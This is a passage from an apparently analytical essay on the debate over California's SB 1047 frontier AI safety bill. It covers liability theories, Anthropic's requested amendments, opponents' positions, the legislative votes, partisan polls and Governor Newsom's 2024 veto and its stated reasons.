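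Supporters replied, as an article on Lawfare did, that tort law already required AI developers to take reasonable care. This duty begins before an accident. A shopkeeper, for example, should salt an icy step when the ice forms, although a customer can sue only after slipping. SB 1047 would have let the state go to court before anyone was harmed. That would have changed the law, but less than requiring developers to get permission to operate.

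### Common law and a duty written by legislators

Common law develops through disputes between particular people. An injured person has to show that the defendant's carelessness caused the injury, and the judge settles only that case. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, described SB 1047 on the Lawfare podcast as a kind of statutory negligence that the government could enforce without a specific harm. Ball agreed. He also shared Anthropic's complaint about the earlier text, that a developer could become liable for breaking a procedure instead of for doing damage.

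The August amendments largely removed this problem for monetary penalties by requiring harm or an imminent threat, with a few exceptions. But a court could still issue an injunction over a breach of procedure alone. A developer whose model had harmed nobody might therefore have had to defend its testing methods in court, which would rarely happen under common law.

Ball also worried about the quality of the court's decision. After a cyberattack, investigators might learn which model the attacker had used but not what the attacker had asked it. An ambitious prosecutor could bring a novel case anyway. One judge would then decide what "materially enabled" meant and what counted as proof, in effect setting a standard for the whole country.

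This could happen without SB 1047, since judges also make new rules in ordinary negligence cases. Ball later stressed this himself. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, he admitted that he had been among those confused about liability during the debate, and concluded that AI was subject to it. In the second part, he described how judges, juries and scholars had built strict product liability in the twentieth century largely without legislative votes. He saw signs that software was losing its informal protection, such as a case against Snap over a filter that displayed users' speed. He therefore called relying on existing law "the highest risk approach" for AI developers.

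If so, a statute might have made developers safer from lawsuits. One compromise he proposed would have let companies or a private standards body set best practices and protected anyone who met them from liability. SB 1047 offered no such protection, because following a good protocol was evidence of reasonable care but was not conclusive. A free-market critic could reasonably have complained that the bill gave developers new duties without giving them certainty about their liability in return.

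People could favor liability without wanting a weaker bill. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI called SB 1047's rules reasonable and proposed adding strict liability. It argued that developers who don't pay for the harm they cause push that cost onto other people, and that products worth more than the harm they do should still be profitable. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan instead defended negligence in a law review article, arguing that it suits general-purpose models better because it takes more account of the benefits that risky activities bring to others.

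### Whether a small agency would stay small

In Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, Ball imagined working at a new agency that policed dangerous frontier models. He reasoned that if people were using models to make weapons and launch $500 million cyberattacks, the FBI would be unlikely to leave the matter to a small office in California, and if they weren't, the staff would have little to do. According to thezvi's summary, Ball and the economist Tyler Cowen warned that regulators in this position look for other things to regulate.

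Ball also expected interest groups to press for more restrictions once the state had a system for imposing them. AI threatened the work of lawyers, teachers, hospital staff and government employees, all of whom had influence in Sacramento. But he thought regulation might instead be too weak. Officials who knew less than the companies might publish vague guidelines full of flowcharts, and the companies might comply as a formality and overlook a real danger. He did not know which outcome was more likely.

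Under the final version, the Board of Frontier Models could not have extended the law to hospital chatbots or lowered the $100 million minimum, and developers would only have had to consider its guidance. Ball said in August that these revisions had significantly reduced his fears about the agency. He still thought the Government Operations Agency was the wrong place for the job because it mainly ran internal services such as personnel and IT.

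His remaining concern was "soft law", nonbinding official statements that companies are afraid to ignore. He cited Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who had praised open models and indicated that the commission would disapprove of companies that later closed theirs. A company that discovered its next open model was dangerous might then hesitate to keep the weights private. The state's guidance under SB 1047 could have had a similar influence, because a court could consult it when judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care.

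The rules for auditors were binding, and Ball thought the state could abuse them. If they required auditors to examine how customers used a model, the developer of an open model could not comply, because it has no record of what people do with their copies. Calvin had described the rules earlier in the discussion as covering how to conduct a fair audit, not how to build a model. The final text let a company release a model without an auditor's approval, but the company still needed an audit every year, so a rule about customer use could have put every open developer in breach.

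A commenter on thezvi's guide went further, imagining Newsom seeing a fake image made with Grok, xAI's chatbot, and telling the Attorney General to find a pretext for shutting Grok down. This would probably have failed in court because the state would have had to prove a violation of rules about critical harm, but the threat of a lawsuit can be enough to influence a company.

The Legislature was more likely than the Board to expand the regulation. It could have widened the law at any time, and having an agency already in place would have made that easier. But it could also have passed a broad AI law without SB 1047, as was clear from the other bills it was considering.

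### One state's law for the whole country

Ball thought policymakers in Brussels and Sacramento had each seen a chance to regulate technology for at least the entire West, and perhaps the whole world. On the Lawfare podcast he called SB 1047 "approximately federal", a phrase he attributed to Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. Every major AI company did business in California and would have had to comply. Ball doubted that Texas would accept rules from Sacramento, and feared that such disputes could deepen the country's political divisions. In Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*, Chau also warned that California could "drag the entire country" toward unpopular regulation.

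Chau drafted a federal bill with Ball and a third author to override state laws of this type, and announced it in From the New World's *Making SB 1047 Illegal*. Calvin answered that Congress could override California whenever it chose, but that waiting for Congress to act was not a credible plan. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who had some sympathy with the critics, told those who wanted a federal law to "prove it" by passing one.

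The critics were right about the bill's reach beyond California, but that reach is a weaker reason to prefer common law, because lawsuits can have the same effect. If a California jury made a developer pay $1 billion for careless testing, the developer would probably change its tests for customers in Texas as well. The objection to the bill's reach is about which government should regulate AI, and a libertarian who accepted it could still have supported the same duties in a federal law.

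### Whether catastrophic risk justifies acting first

Supporters' main reply to all of these arguments was that a court cannot undo a catastrophe. The company responsible would also go bankrupt long before compensating the victims, the limit of liability that Shavell had described.

Ball eventually accepted much of the point. His 2025 essay proposed that AI systems could negotiate contracts for business customers to settle who would pay if something went wrong. A reader objected on Hyperdimensional that a contract offers nothing to an injured bystander who never signed it. Ball's proposal did include compensation for third parties, but he acknowledged that it did not suit something like an accidental pandemic. He wrote that liability alone "only weakly incentivizes companies" to guard against such events, because the possible losses are so extreme that managers tend not to think about them.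 He suggested that collective insurance, like the federally supported system for nuclear power, might eventually help.

The remaining disagreement was about how likely these events were and how much evidence a legislature should need. In August 2024, Ball called this the fundamental question. He thought society would need radically new institutions if AI was going to make huge advances every 18 to 24 months for at least six years. But he also took seriously the investor Martin Casado's argument that models only fit patterns in their training data and would struggle with the many new situations in the world, as self-driving cars had. Ball wanted to wait, and trusted Congress to act if a new model did something frightening.

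Suppose, for illustration, that five companies each spent $15 million a year on compliance, $75 million in total, and that a catastrophe would cost $500 billion. The duties would be worth their cost if they reduced the yearly chance of catastrophe by 0.015 percentage points, or about one in 6,700. If they also kept $10 billion a year of useful products off the market, the reduction would have to be about 2 percentage points. People who thought catastrophe was unlikely could therefore still support the bill if they expected little lost innovation. Justifying the bill despite large losses required much better evidence, which nobody had.

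Waiting for evidence is sensible only if the first warning is a worrying test result or a small accident rather than the catastrophe itself. Calvin added that a frightened government would act badly, with a few national security officials making decisions in secret, as he thought had happened with the Patriot Act. Ball agreed that this was the major risk of his own approach. He conceded that there was "not a good classical liberal story" about how to govern AI with general human-level abilities, and that his fellow enthusiasts for rapid progress had no good plan for it either.

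Some people who distrusted government supported the bill anyway. A commenter on *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* explained that people with libertarian sensibilities were making an exception because of AI's potential for catastrophe. This exception is hard to limit, since any interest group can claim that the danger it worries about is catastrophic. But without the exception, legal action would have to wait until someone was harmed, even when the harm could be too large for any court to remedy.

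### What the critics accepted later

Disclosure partly answered Ball's objection, because it would produce some of the evidence he wanted. On October 4, 2024, five days after the veto, he said that publishing safety plans was "a good idea in general for the industry". He pointed out that the public argument depended on where AI was heading, and that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta knew far more about this than anyone outside. He thought audits of safety plans and protection for whistleblowers might also be worth enacting separately from the rest of SB 1047, preferably in a federal law. In August he had said that a simplified federal version of the bill could "basically get the job done" for the next few years.

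R Street did not do the same. After the Senate rejected a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025, R Street's Adam Thierer argued that the decision had cleared the way for Democratic states to pursue a "fear-based" agenda, according to The American Spectator's *Newsom Goes Easy on AI — for Now*. That September, he told a House committee that Congress needed a national framework to stop states from importing European-style regulation (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*). In *America’s AI future lies in the hands of California’s governor*, published later that year, R Street welcomed Newsom's veto of a bill on children's use of chatbots but complained about the "flurry" of other AI regulations he had signed.

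Ball had moved further by then. In July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that laws on frontier AI should apply to large developers, not to particular models or their uses. Ball had written the paper before joining the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Ramakrishnan had argued during the SB 1047 debate that developers already owed the public reasonable care. Ball had left the White House by the time Wiener's narrower successor bill, SB 53, was nearing a decision. He told Transformer, for *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, that he put the odds of Newsom signing it by the end of September at about 75 percent.

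## Why the amendments did not end the opposition

By mid-August 2024, most of the leading opponents had put their complaints in writing. Wiener's August 15 amendments addressed several of these complaints, but hardly any of the opponents changed their position. Anthropic moved furthest, though it did not quite endorse the bill.

### Anthropic's offer in July

On July 23, Anthropic (2024) sent a "Support if Amended" letter to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, saying it would not support the bill as written. Anthropic did agree with the bill's aim. It thought future models would probably be capable of catastrophic harm and that companies had too little incentive to prevent such harm. It had already applied its own safety policy to two major product launches and found the burden reasonable.

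Anthropic's main objection was to pre-harm enforcement. Under the July text, the state could have sought large penalties for an inadequate safety protocol even if nobody had been hurt. Anthropic thought this might suit an industry with established best practices, but AI safety had none. Its executives had spent months drafting the company's safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. Anthropic warned that state officials who had never built a frontier model might "simply be wrong" about which precautions worked.

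Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Each developer would decide what to put in its protocol and publish it. Before any harm, the state could act only if a developer had no protocol, ignored it or lied about it, or if a catastrophe was imminent. If a catastrophe happened and a defect in the protocol had materially contributed, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. A company that considered catastrophic risk a fantasy could write a thin protocol and would face liability only if it turned out to be wrong. Anthropic hoped this would appeal to "honest skeptics".

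In its letter, Anthropic also answered the laptop comparison that Dean Ball and others had used against the bill. It agreed that a court should not blame a laptop's manufacturer for a terrorist attack planned on the laptop, because the manufacturer could not have prevented the attack. But a developer can train a model to refuse to help, so Anthropic thought developers had a duty to look for catastrophic uses and take reasonable measures against them.

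The threat of liability is weakest for the largest catastrophes, for the reason Shavell gave, and those were the catastrophes Anthropic most wanted to prevent. The exception for imminent danger would have helped only if someone noticed the danger in time.

Anthropic promised to support the bill if Wiener accepted every change. He accepted about half, and Anthropic had said it "may or may not" support the bill if he accepted only some.

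| Anthropic's request | Final text |
|---|---|
| Restrict enforcement before harm to missing, ignored or dishonest protocols and imminent catastrophes | Most penalties require harm or an imminent threat, but injunctions remain available for any violation |
| Consider the quality of the protocol when judging reasonable care | Adopted |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but the Government Operations Agency takes over several of its functions |
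| Remove references to perjury | Adopted |
| Remove rules on uniform prices | Adopted |
| Make fine-tuners responsible above $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | Above $10 million and 3 × 10^25 operations |
| Remove customer checks by computing clusters | Kept |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | Kept at 72 hours |
| Restrict whistleblower rules to direct employees and to problems with the protocol | Broader rules kept |
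| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm | Kept |

### Anthropic's judgment in August

On August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between its own proposal and the original version. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but added, "we are not certain of this."

Amodei saw the greatest benefit in requiring every frontier developer to adopt a protocol and be honest about it. Some companies still had no protocol, and nothing prevented the others from misrepresenting their test results. He also approved of linking a developer's liability to the quality of its protocol, which he expected would encourage companies to study risks they might otherwise neglect. He thought serious misuse might be possible within one to three years and doubted that Congress would act in time.

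Amodei's main reservation was about audits. Auditors would follow binding state rules and check compliance with the entire bill, including the duty of reasonable care, so they might end up deciding how much care was reasonable. He did not expect this to cause unnecessary enforcement, but he found the wording ambiguous. He also worried that the Attorney General could overreach by seeking injunctions before any harm occurred. He thought the burdens would be manageable if officials used judgment.

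In its letter, Anthropic gave Newsom reasons to sign the bill but did not ask him to. The company had got about half of what it wanted, which suggests that amendments could win partial support from a company that said in advance what it needed. Most of the other opponents had been less specific, or wanted something that amendments could not provide.

### OpenAI, Musk and the Democrats in Congress

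OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener written on the same day as Anthropic's second letter. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks were matters of national security. He wrote that federal agencies had the expertise to handle them, and that states would dilute it by competing for the same scarce specialists. He also feared that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. His mention of the Board of Frontier Models inside the Government Operations Agency shows that he was writing about the amended text.

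According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". This was almost right, since Kwon objected to giving state officials responsibility for weapons risks but did not call any of the developers' duties too expensive or too vague. His argument would have applied equally to a much weaker state law on the same risks, though he accepted state laws on other subjects, such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

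Kwon named three federal bills that OpenAI supported. As he described them, one would give congressional backing to the U.S. AI Safety Institute, one would widen access to research resources, and one would fund AI education. None of these descriptions included a duty for developers to write or follow a safety plan. OpenAI may have sincerely preferred federal regulation, but in August 2024 the practical alternative to SB 1047 was continuing to rely on voluntary commitments. Two former OpenAI employees made a similar point to Newsom. *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* (Crouse, 2024) quoted them as saying that OpenAI opposed "even the extremely light-touch requirements" it claimed to follow already. OpenAI said they had mischaracterized its position.

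Elon Musk supported the bill on August 26. In a post quoted in KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’* (2024), he wrote that it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill. Musk owned a frontier developer, xAI, which would probably have had to follow the bill's rules. But he had favored AI regulation for more than 20 years, so his support is poor evidence that the amendments persuaded anyone.

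Eight California Democrats in the House of Representatives had asked Newsom on August 15 to veto the bill if it passed. Two of them wrote again after the amendments, this time to the Speaker of the Assembly. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) credited Wiener with "great improvements" and welcomed the new public reporting requirements, but they still opposed the bill.

Their letter omitted the complaints in Lofgren's August 7 letter about kill switches, which the amendments had addressed, and about compulsory guidance that did not yet exist. They repeated her complaints about weak evidence and harm to open models, and also argued that states should defer to Congress on this subject. Lofgren and Eshoo had defended California's privacy and clean air laws against federal preemption, so they did not hold this view about state laws in general.

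They added that restricting open models in California would achieve little, because Californians could download the same models if they were released in another state. That is true if the developer does no business in California, but the companies most likely to train such models did business there. Lofgren and Eshoo preferred controls on the physical tools needed to make weapons, which would help against a biological attack but not against a cyberattack on a power grid.

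Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, joined the opposition after the amendments. Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024) quoted her calling the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed". Politico had reported that Wiener might run against Pelosi's daughter for Pelosi's seat, but Pelosi told KQED that her position had nothing to do with elections. London Breed, the mayor of San Francisco and a longtime ally of Wiener, also wanted more work done before the state legislated.

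| Actor | Position before August 15 | Main demand | What the amendments gave | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Support if amended | Deterrence in place of pre-harm enforcement | About half of its requests | Benefits likely outweigh costs |
| OpenAI | In talks with Wiener's staff | Federal regulation | Nothing on this point | Opposed |
| Meta and Google | Critical | Less responsibility for misuse, in Meta's case | A $10 million minimum for fine-tuning | Still critical |
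| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Clearer standards, no sworn judgments about risk | Reasonable care, no perjury clause | Opposed |
| California Democrats in Congress | Eight opposed | More study, then deference to Congress | Public reporting and a clearer shutdown rule | Opposed, with Pelosi joining them |
| Elon Musk | In favor of AI regulation generally | None specific to the bill | Not applicable | Supported the bill |

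### The votes in Sacramento

The amendments did not reduce opposition in the Legislature either. LegiScan's *Votes* (2024) lists seven committee and floor votes between April 2 and July 2, with only two noes in total. One of those noes came on May 21, when the Senate passed the bill 32–1. On August 29, the Senate approved the amended version 30–9.

Support in the Senate fell by only two votes between May and August. Seven senators did not vote in May and only one did not vote in August, so most of the increase in opposition could have come from senators who had not voted in May. At least one senator must have switched from yes to no, because nine voted no in August, and only eight had opposed the bill or not voted in May.

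In California, a bill needs yes votes from a majority of all the members of a chamber, which is 21 in the Senate, so not voting has the same effect on whether the bill passes as voting no. But senators who voted no on SB 1047 in August put their opposition on record.

Party politics may explain much of this. Nine senators voted against SB 1047, and Plural Policy's roll call on another bill shows nine Republicans in the Senate, including Marie Alvarado-Gil, who had left the Democrats that August. The matching totals do not prove that all nine votes came from Republicans, but the Assembly was dividing by party too. According to KQED, its Appropriations Committee passed the bill along party lines. The committee voted on August 15, so the split can hardly have been a reaction to weeks of debate about the softened text. Some Republicans did support the bill. ABC News' *California advances landmark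 legislation to regulate large AI models* quoted one of them, Devon Mathis, arguing on the Assembly floor that Big Tech should have to follow "some kind of a rule, not a lot, but something".

The Assembly vote was also closer than the official 48–16. KQED first reported 41 votes in favor, the minimum needed to pass a bill in the 80-seat chamber. Assembly members can add their votes later the same day if this does not change the outcome, so seven of them probably waited until the bill had passed.

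The bill was also much better known by August. Lofgren admitted in her first letter that she had not expected it to move so quickly. In May it was obscure enough that a senator could vote for it without annoying anyone important, but by late August voting for it meant disagreeing with OpenAI, Meta, Google and Pelosi.

### What the polls measured

Both sides claimed public support, and their polls produced opposite results.

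| Poll | Who paid for it | Who was asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, July 9 | The institute | Californians | 59% support, 20% oppose |
| AI Policy Institute, August 4–5 | The institute | Californians | 65% support, 25% oppose |
| AI Policy Institute, August 25–26 | The institute | Californians | 70% support, 13% oppose |
| YouGov | Economic Security Project | Voters nationwide | 78% support |
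| David Binder Research | Center for AI Safety | Californians | 77% support required safety tests |
| California Chamber of Commerce | The Chamber | Californians | 28% support, 46% oppose |

None of the organizations that paid for these polls was neutral. Crouse describes the AI Policy Institute as pro-regulation. The Economic Security Project and the Center for AI Safety were linked to groups that sponsored the bill, and the Chamber had opposed it since the spring.

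The wording of the questions probably affected the results more than anything that happened between the polls. In early August, the AI Policy Institute described a law requiring safety tests and making developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken appropriate precautions. The description was reasonably accurate but left out the costs. David Binder Research asked about a general proposal to test AI models, which is easier to support than a particular bill with audits and penalties.

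The Chamber's question was worse. It gave no argument for the bill and described a new state agency that would determine how companies could develop AI models, potentially billions in fines for small startups that disobeyed state bureaucrats, and companies taking jobs out of California. The description of the agency was misleading even before Wiener removed the agency from the bill on August 15, because since July developers had only needed to consider its guidance. A small startup could not have faced billions in fines. At 10 percent of computing costs, a $1 billion penalty for a first violation would have required a $10 billion training run.

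Support was 28 percent in one poll and 70 percent in another, which suggests that most respondents had no settled opinion and reacted to the description they heard. In the institute's polls, opposition fell from 25 percent before the amendments to 13 percent after them, but voters who had barely heard of the bill were unlikely to be responding to a change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care." A legislator could not have learned much from these polls about how constituents would react to a vote on the actual text.

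### Four explanations

**Some opponents rejected any binding state rule.** This explanation fits OpenAI best, because Kwon objected to a state regulating frontier models, and no amendment to the bill could have resolved that. It partly fits Lofgren and Eshoo, but they also thought the evidence was too weak, an objection that would have applied to a similar federal law. It fits Andreessen Horowitz less well, because the firm went through the text and criticized particular provisions. A firm that opposed regulation in general would not usually need to do that, though lawyers can find provisions to criticize in any bill.

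**The remaining duties were still heavy.** Anthropic, which was close to supporting the bill, listed several burdens that Wiener had kept. Comparing Anthropic with Meta also supports this explanation. Anthropic sold access to closed models and already had a safety policy, so the final bill would have changed relatively little for it, while Meta still faced the extra legal risk of publishing its models' weights. But OpenAI had a similar business to Anthropic's and its own safety framework, so the two companies should have reached similar conclusions if the duties were the main problem.

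**The concessions came after opinions had formed.** Wiener announced the amendments 16 days before the end of the session. *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), which requested a veto and was dated a week later, did not mention them. It cited Lofgren's August 7 letter and Representative Ro Khanna's August 13 statement for its concerns about the bill's scope, but both were about the earlier version. Anthropic also thought timing had mattered. Amodei told Newsom that supporters had underrated the importance of avoiding unnecessary burdens "until very late in the process".

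Misleading news coverage probably did not sustain the opposition, because some of it made the bill sound less strict than it was. KQED reported that the Attorney General could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe, though injunctions remained available. *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024) put the maximum penalty for a first violation at $50,000, but that limit applied to operators of computing clusters, not developers.

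Timing also doesn't explain the opposition of those who read most closely. Lofgren and Eshoo had a staff memo on the amendments and praised some of them, but still opposed the bill. Pelosi and OpenAI issued their statements after August 15, so neither had simply failed to update an old letter.

**Opponents had little to lose by continuing to oppose the bill.** Suppose complying with the bill would cost a company $10 million a year, and the company's opposition would make a veto 10 percentage points more likely. Opposing the bill would save it an expected $1 million a year, for little more than the effort of writing a letter. If amendments halved the cost of compliance, opposing it would still save an expected $500,000 a year. A company that cares only about its own costs would keep opposing the bill until the expected saving was worth less than the effort of writing the letter.

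Wiener could have changed this calculation by making his concessions depend on public support, or by convincing companies that a veto would lead to a stricter law. He appears to have done neither, so companies received the concessions without giving anything in return. He told KQED that he made the changes largely to improve the bill's chances with legislators and Newsom while the state had a huge budget deficit. Eliminating a new office made sense for that reason, whether or not any company endorsed the amended bill.

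This explanation is the hardest to test because it fits almost any objection an opponent might make in public. It also doesn't account for Musk's support for the bill, since he could have stayed silent, let other companies fight it, and benefited from a veto.

Records of the private negotiations would help most in explaining why the opposition continued. If OpenAI or Meta offered to drop its opposition in return for particular changes and Wiener refused, the remaining duties probably mattered. If neither company made such an offer, principle or bargaining is the more likely explanation. Lobbying reports are less useful, since California employers list the bills they lobbied on but not how much they spent on each.

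The opponents' later behavior would also help explain their opposition. A company that objects to any state regulation should fight even a mild California law, while a company worried about liability should accept one that requires only disclosure. A company that was holding out for more concessions should become more cooperative when it expects a stricter law if negotiations fail. For those who said Congress should decide, the clearest test would be whether they supported a federal bill with the same duties as SB 1047. Supporting such a bill would mean accepting those duties, which they did not have to do when they called for federal rules in August 2024.

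## The governor's veto and whether its reasons hold up

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, ignored how people would use a model, and lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. He did not mention kill switches, unclear standards or developers' responsibility for other people's misuse, which took up most of the opponents' letters.

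### The three objections

Newsom wrote that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered, and that a law that left them out might give the public a "false sense of security". For example, a $5 million model trained only on biological data might, if it was good at designing viruses, be more dangerous than a general chatbot that cost 50 times as much, but its developer would have had none of the bill's safety duties. President Biden's executive order had dealt with this case by setting a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. SB 1047 copied the order's general threshold but left this one out.

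Newsom said the main question was whether to regulate models by their cost and computing power or by their "actual risks". SB 1047 would have used both. Its compute threshold determined which models developers had to test, and the tests were meant to measure the risk. A developer knows roughly how much computing a model will need before training it, but has to test the model to find out how dangerous it is. Testing every model would have been expensive for small developers. A $2 million set of tests would add 2 percent to the cost of a $100 million training run, but 40 percent to the cost of a $5 million one.

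Newsom's second objection was that the bill did not consider whether a model was used for critical decisions, with sensitive data or in a high-risk setting. He said it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This was literally true, because a developer would have had to assess a covered model before using it, even just to answer questions about phone bills. But as Mowshowitz pointed out, the bill did not restrict functions. It required the developer to establish that the model was safe to release, and customers could then use it for anything lawful.

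Knowing a model's intended use would not have helped much with the harms SB 1047 covered. A general model that answers billing questions for one customer may help another write malicious software. Intended use matters more for other harms, such as a health insurer's software wrongly denying claims for treatment, but the bill did not cover those.

Newsom did not define the "trajectory analysis" he wanted. *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (California Governor's Office, 2024), released the same day, described a study of frontier models' capabilities and risks. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill, would help lead the study with Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley, and Tino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment. Presumably they would estimate how quickly dangerous abilities were developing. The California Governor's Office (2025)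 released the group's final report the following June.

The objection had some merit. Wiener's threshold relied on the finding that average performance improves with training compute, but nobody had shown that danger begins at 10^26 operations. However, the bill the Legislature passed included a procedure for correcting the number. The Government Operations Agency would have updated the thresholds each year, and would have had to consider the scientific literature and how much computing had gone into any models found likely to cause critical harm. Developers' test records could have supplied some of that evidence.

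Newsom wrote that regulation had to keep pace with the technology, but he did not mention these annual updates. His criticism was more justified for the $100 million minimum, which the agency could not lower.

### What Newsom accepted

Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that bad actors should face clear and enforceable consequences. He also rejected the claim that California had no role in regulating AI's national security risks, and thought a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. These views contradicted OpenAI's main argument against the bill and much of Lofgren and Eshoo's.

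Newsom was closer to the industry in wanting regulators to consider how people use AI. NetChoice and its allies had similarly complained that the bill regulated development instead of misuse. But they wanted to relieve developers of duties, while Newsom's complaint about small models implies that more developers should have them. A law that took his complaint literally would have covered many of the startups and university laboratories that Wiener had deliberately left out.

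*California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) reported that Newsom thought the bill was too broad, while Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported that he thought it focused too much on the largest models. Both reports were accurate, because Newsom thought the bill covered too few models and too many uses of the models it did cover.

The bill's opponents did not seem to notice that Newsom might want broader regulation. Mowshowitz quoted Nancy Pelosi thanking him for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia" to dominate AI, although Newsom had just criticized the bill for leaving small models alone. In the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), Lofgren repeated her view that the federal government should handle the issue.

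Dean Ball, who had opposed the bill, was more worried about what might replace it. He pointed out that because of one of Newsom's executive orders, companies seeking state contracts already had to document all their uses of generative AI. He feared that lawmakers would extend such requirements to ordinary businesses.

### Wiener's reply

Senator Scott Wiener thought Newsom had contradicted himself. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he summarized the veto message as saying "that the bill doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". A person can believe both, as Newsom apparently did. But someone who mainly feared that the bill missed dangerous small models could have signed it and asked the Legislature to cover those models the next year.

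Wiener also called it "patently absurd" to suggest that the bill lacked an empirical basis, because leading AI researchers had helped write it. This did not fully answer Newsom, who was asking for measurements. Researchers can have good reasons to expect a danger without having measured it.

Wiener had a stronger argument about timing. He said he would have welcomed Newsom's suggestions while he could still change the text. In KQED's *California Blinks*, he said the governor's office had not engaged with his office during the bill's passage. Newsom did sometimes negotiate over bills he disliked. When he vetoed a bill on driverless trucks that same weekend, he said in his message that he had offered several amendments. Newsom could also have asked for SB 1047 to cover more models if he had wanted that.

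Wiener exaggerated when he said that the veto left AI companies with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". Newsom had just signed AB 2013, for example, which required developers to publish information about their training data. But none of the 17 AI bills he said he had signed that month required developers to test whether their models could help cause a catastrophe.

### Reporting and guesses about his motives

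Before he vetoed the bill, Newsom gave a different reason for hesitating. On September 17, Bloomberg's *Newsom says he’s concerned about chilling effect of AI bill* (2024) reported that he feared it would discourage AI development in California. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said. He was also considering which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical. His veto message mentioned innovation only briefly, but these remarks suggest that it mattered more to him than the bill's failure to cover smaller models.

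Mowshowitz looked for signs of this chilling effect in share prices. On the day of Newsom's remarks, traders on the prediction market Polymarket cut the bill's chances of becoming law from 46 to 20 percent, but big technology companies' share prices barely moved. They barely moved after the veto either.

This is evidence against the most alarming predictions, but not against smaller costs. If investors had expected the law to cut the chipmaker Nvidia's value by 20 percent, a 26-point fall in the law's chances should have raised the share price by about 5 percent. If they had expected a 1 percent loss, the price would have risen by only about a quarter of a percent, too little to distinguish from ordinary daily changes.

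The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) documented Newsom's ties to the tech industry. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to his campaign against the 2021 recall. Facebook and Google had spent nearly $800,000 lobbying on SB 1047 and dozens of other policies in the first half of 2024. Newsom said that a decision on a bill like this one "depends on who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive they were.

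These facts show that the industry had access to Newsom, but not that it changed his mind. He also heard from the bill's supporters, including more than 100 Hollywood figures. He sometimes signed laws that technology companies opposed. That year he signed SB 976, which limited addictive social media feeds for children, over the objections of NetChoice and Chamber of Progress, whose members included Meta and Google.

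Members of Congress probably had some influence on the veto. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024) reported that Newsom vetoed the bill "at the urging of" critics who included eight California Democrats. The eight had warned in a letter of needless risks to the state's economy. CSET reported that observers saw their opposition and the industry's lobbying as key factors, though these observers were judging from outside. If the letter influenced Newsom, its economic argument probably persuaded him more than an appeal to leave the matter to Congress, since he said California might have to act alone.

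The claims about Newsom's presidential ambitions are mostly guesswork. Transformer's opinion piece *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* said that Andreessen Horowitz had hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist close to Newsom, and that Ron Conway, a major Democratic donor with stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, had reportedly fought the bill. Conway was one of the recall donors the Los Angeles Times had named. The piece concluded that Newsom had found it too damaging to alienate such people with a presidential campaign ahead, but it offered no direct evidence of what he was thinking.

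Kamala Harris was the Democratic nominee at the time, so Newsom's own ambitions were presumably on hold, according to KQED. A future candidate also had reasons to sign the bill. In a poll that Ball had helped to word, 62 percent of respondents supported it and 25 percent opposed it.

Thad Kousser, a political scientist at UC San Diego, gave KQED a simpler explanation. Many officials in Sacramento could not predict how the bill would affect the industry, and after hearing so many warnings, they may have decided a veto was safer. Kousser was guessing too, but his explanation fits Newsom's public remarks and does not depend on a secret bargain.

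The other AI bills Newsom signed are some evidence that he sincerely preferred to regulate uses of AI. Many covered particular applications, such as sexual deepfakes or messages that health care providers send to patients. But he was not consistent, because AB 2013 applied to developers of generative AI regardless of how people used it. He also signed SB 896, which required the state's emergency services office to study AI threats to critical infrastructure and would cost developers much less than SB 1047's safety duties.

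Mowshowitz didn't believe the objection about small models, arguing that Newsom would have been even more likely to veto a broader bill. Ball thought Newsom sincerely wanted more regulation later. Both could be right if Newsom was willing to regulate AI eventually but chose an objection that sounded better than protecting an industry.

### The size threshold after two years

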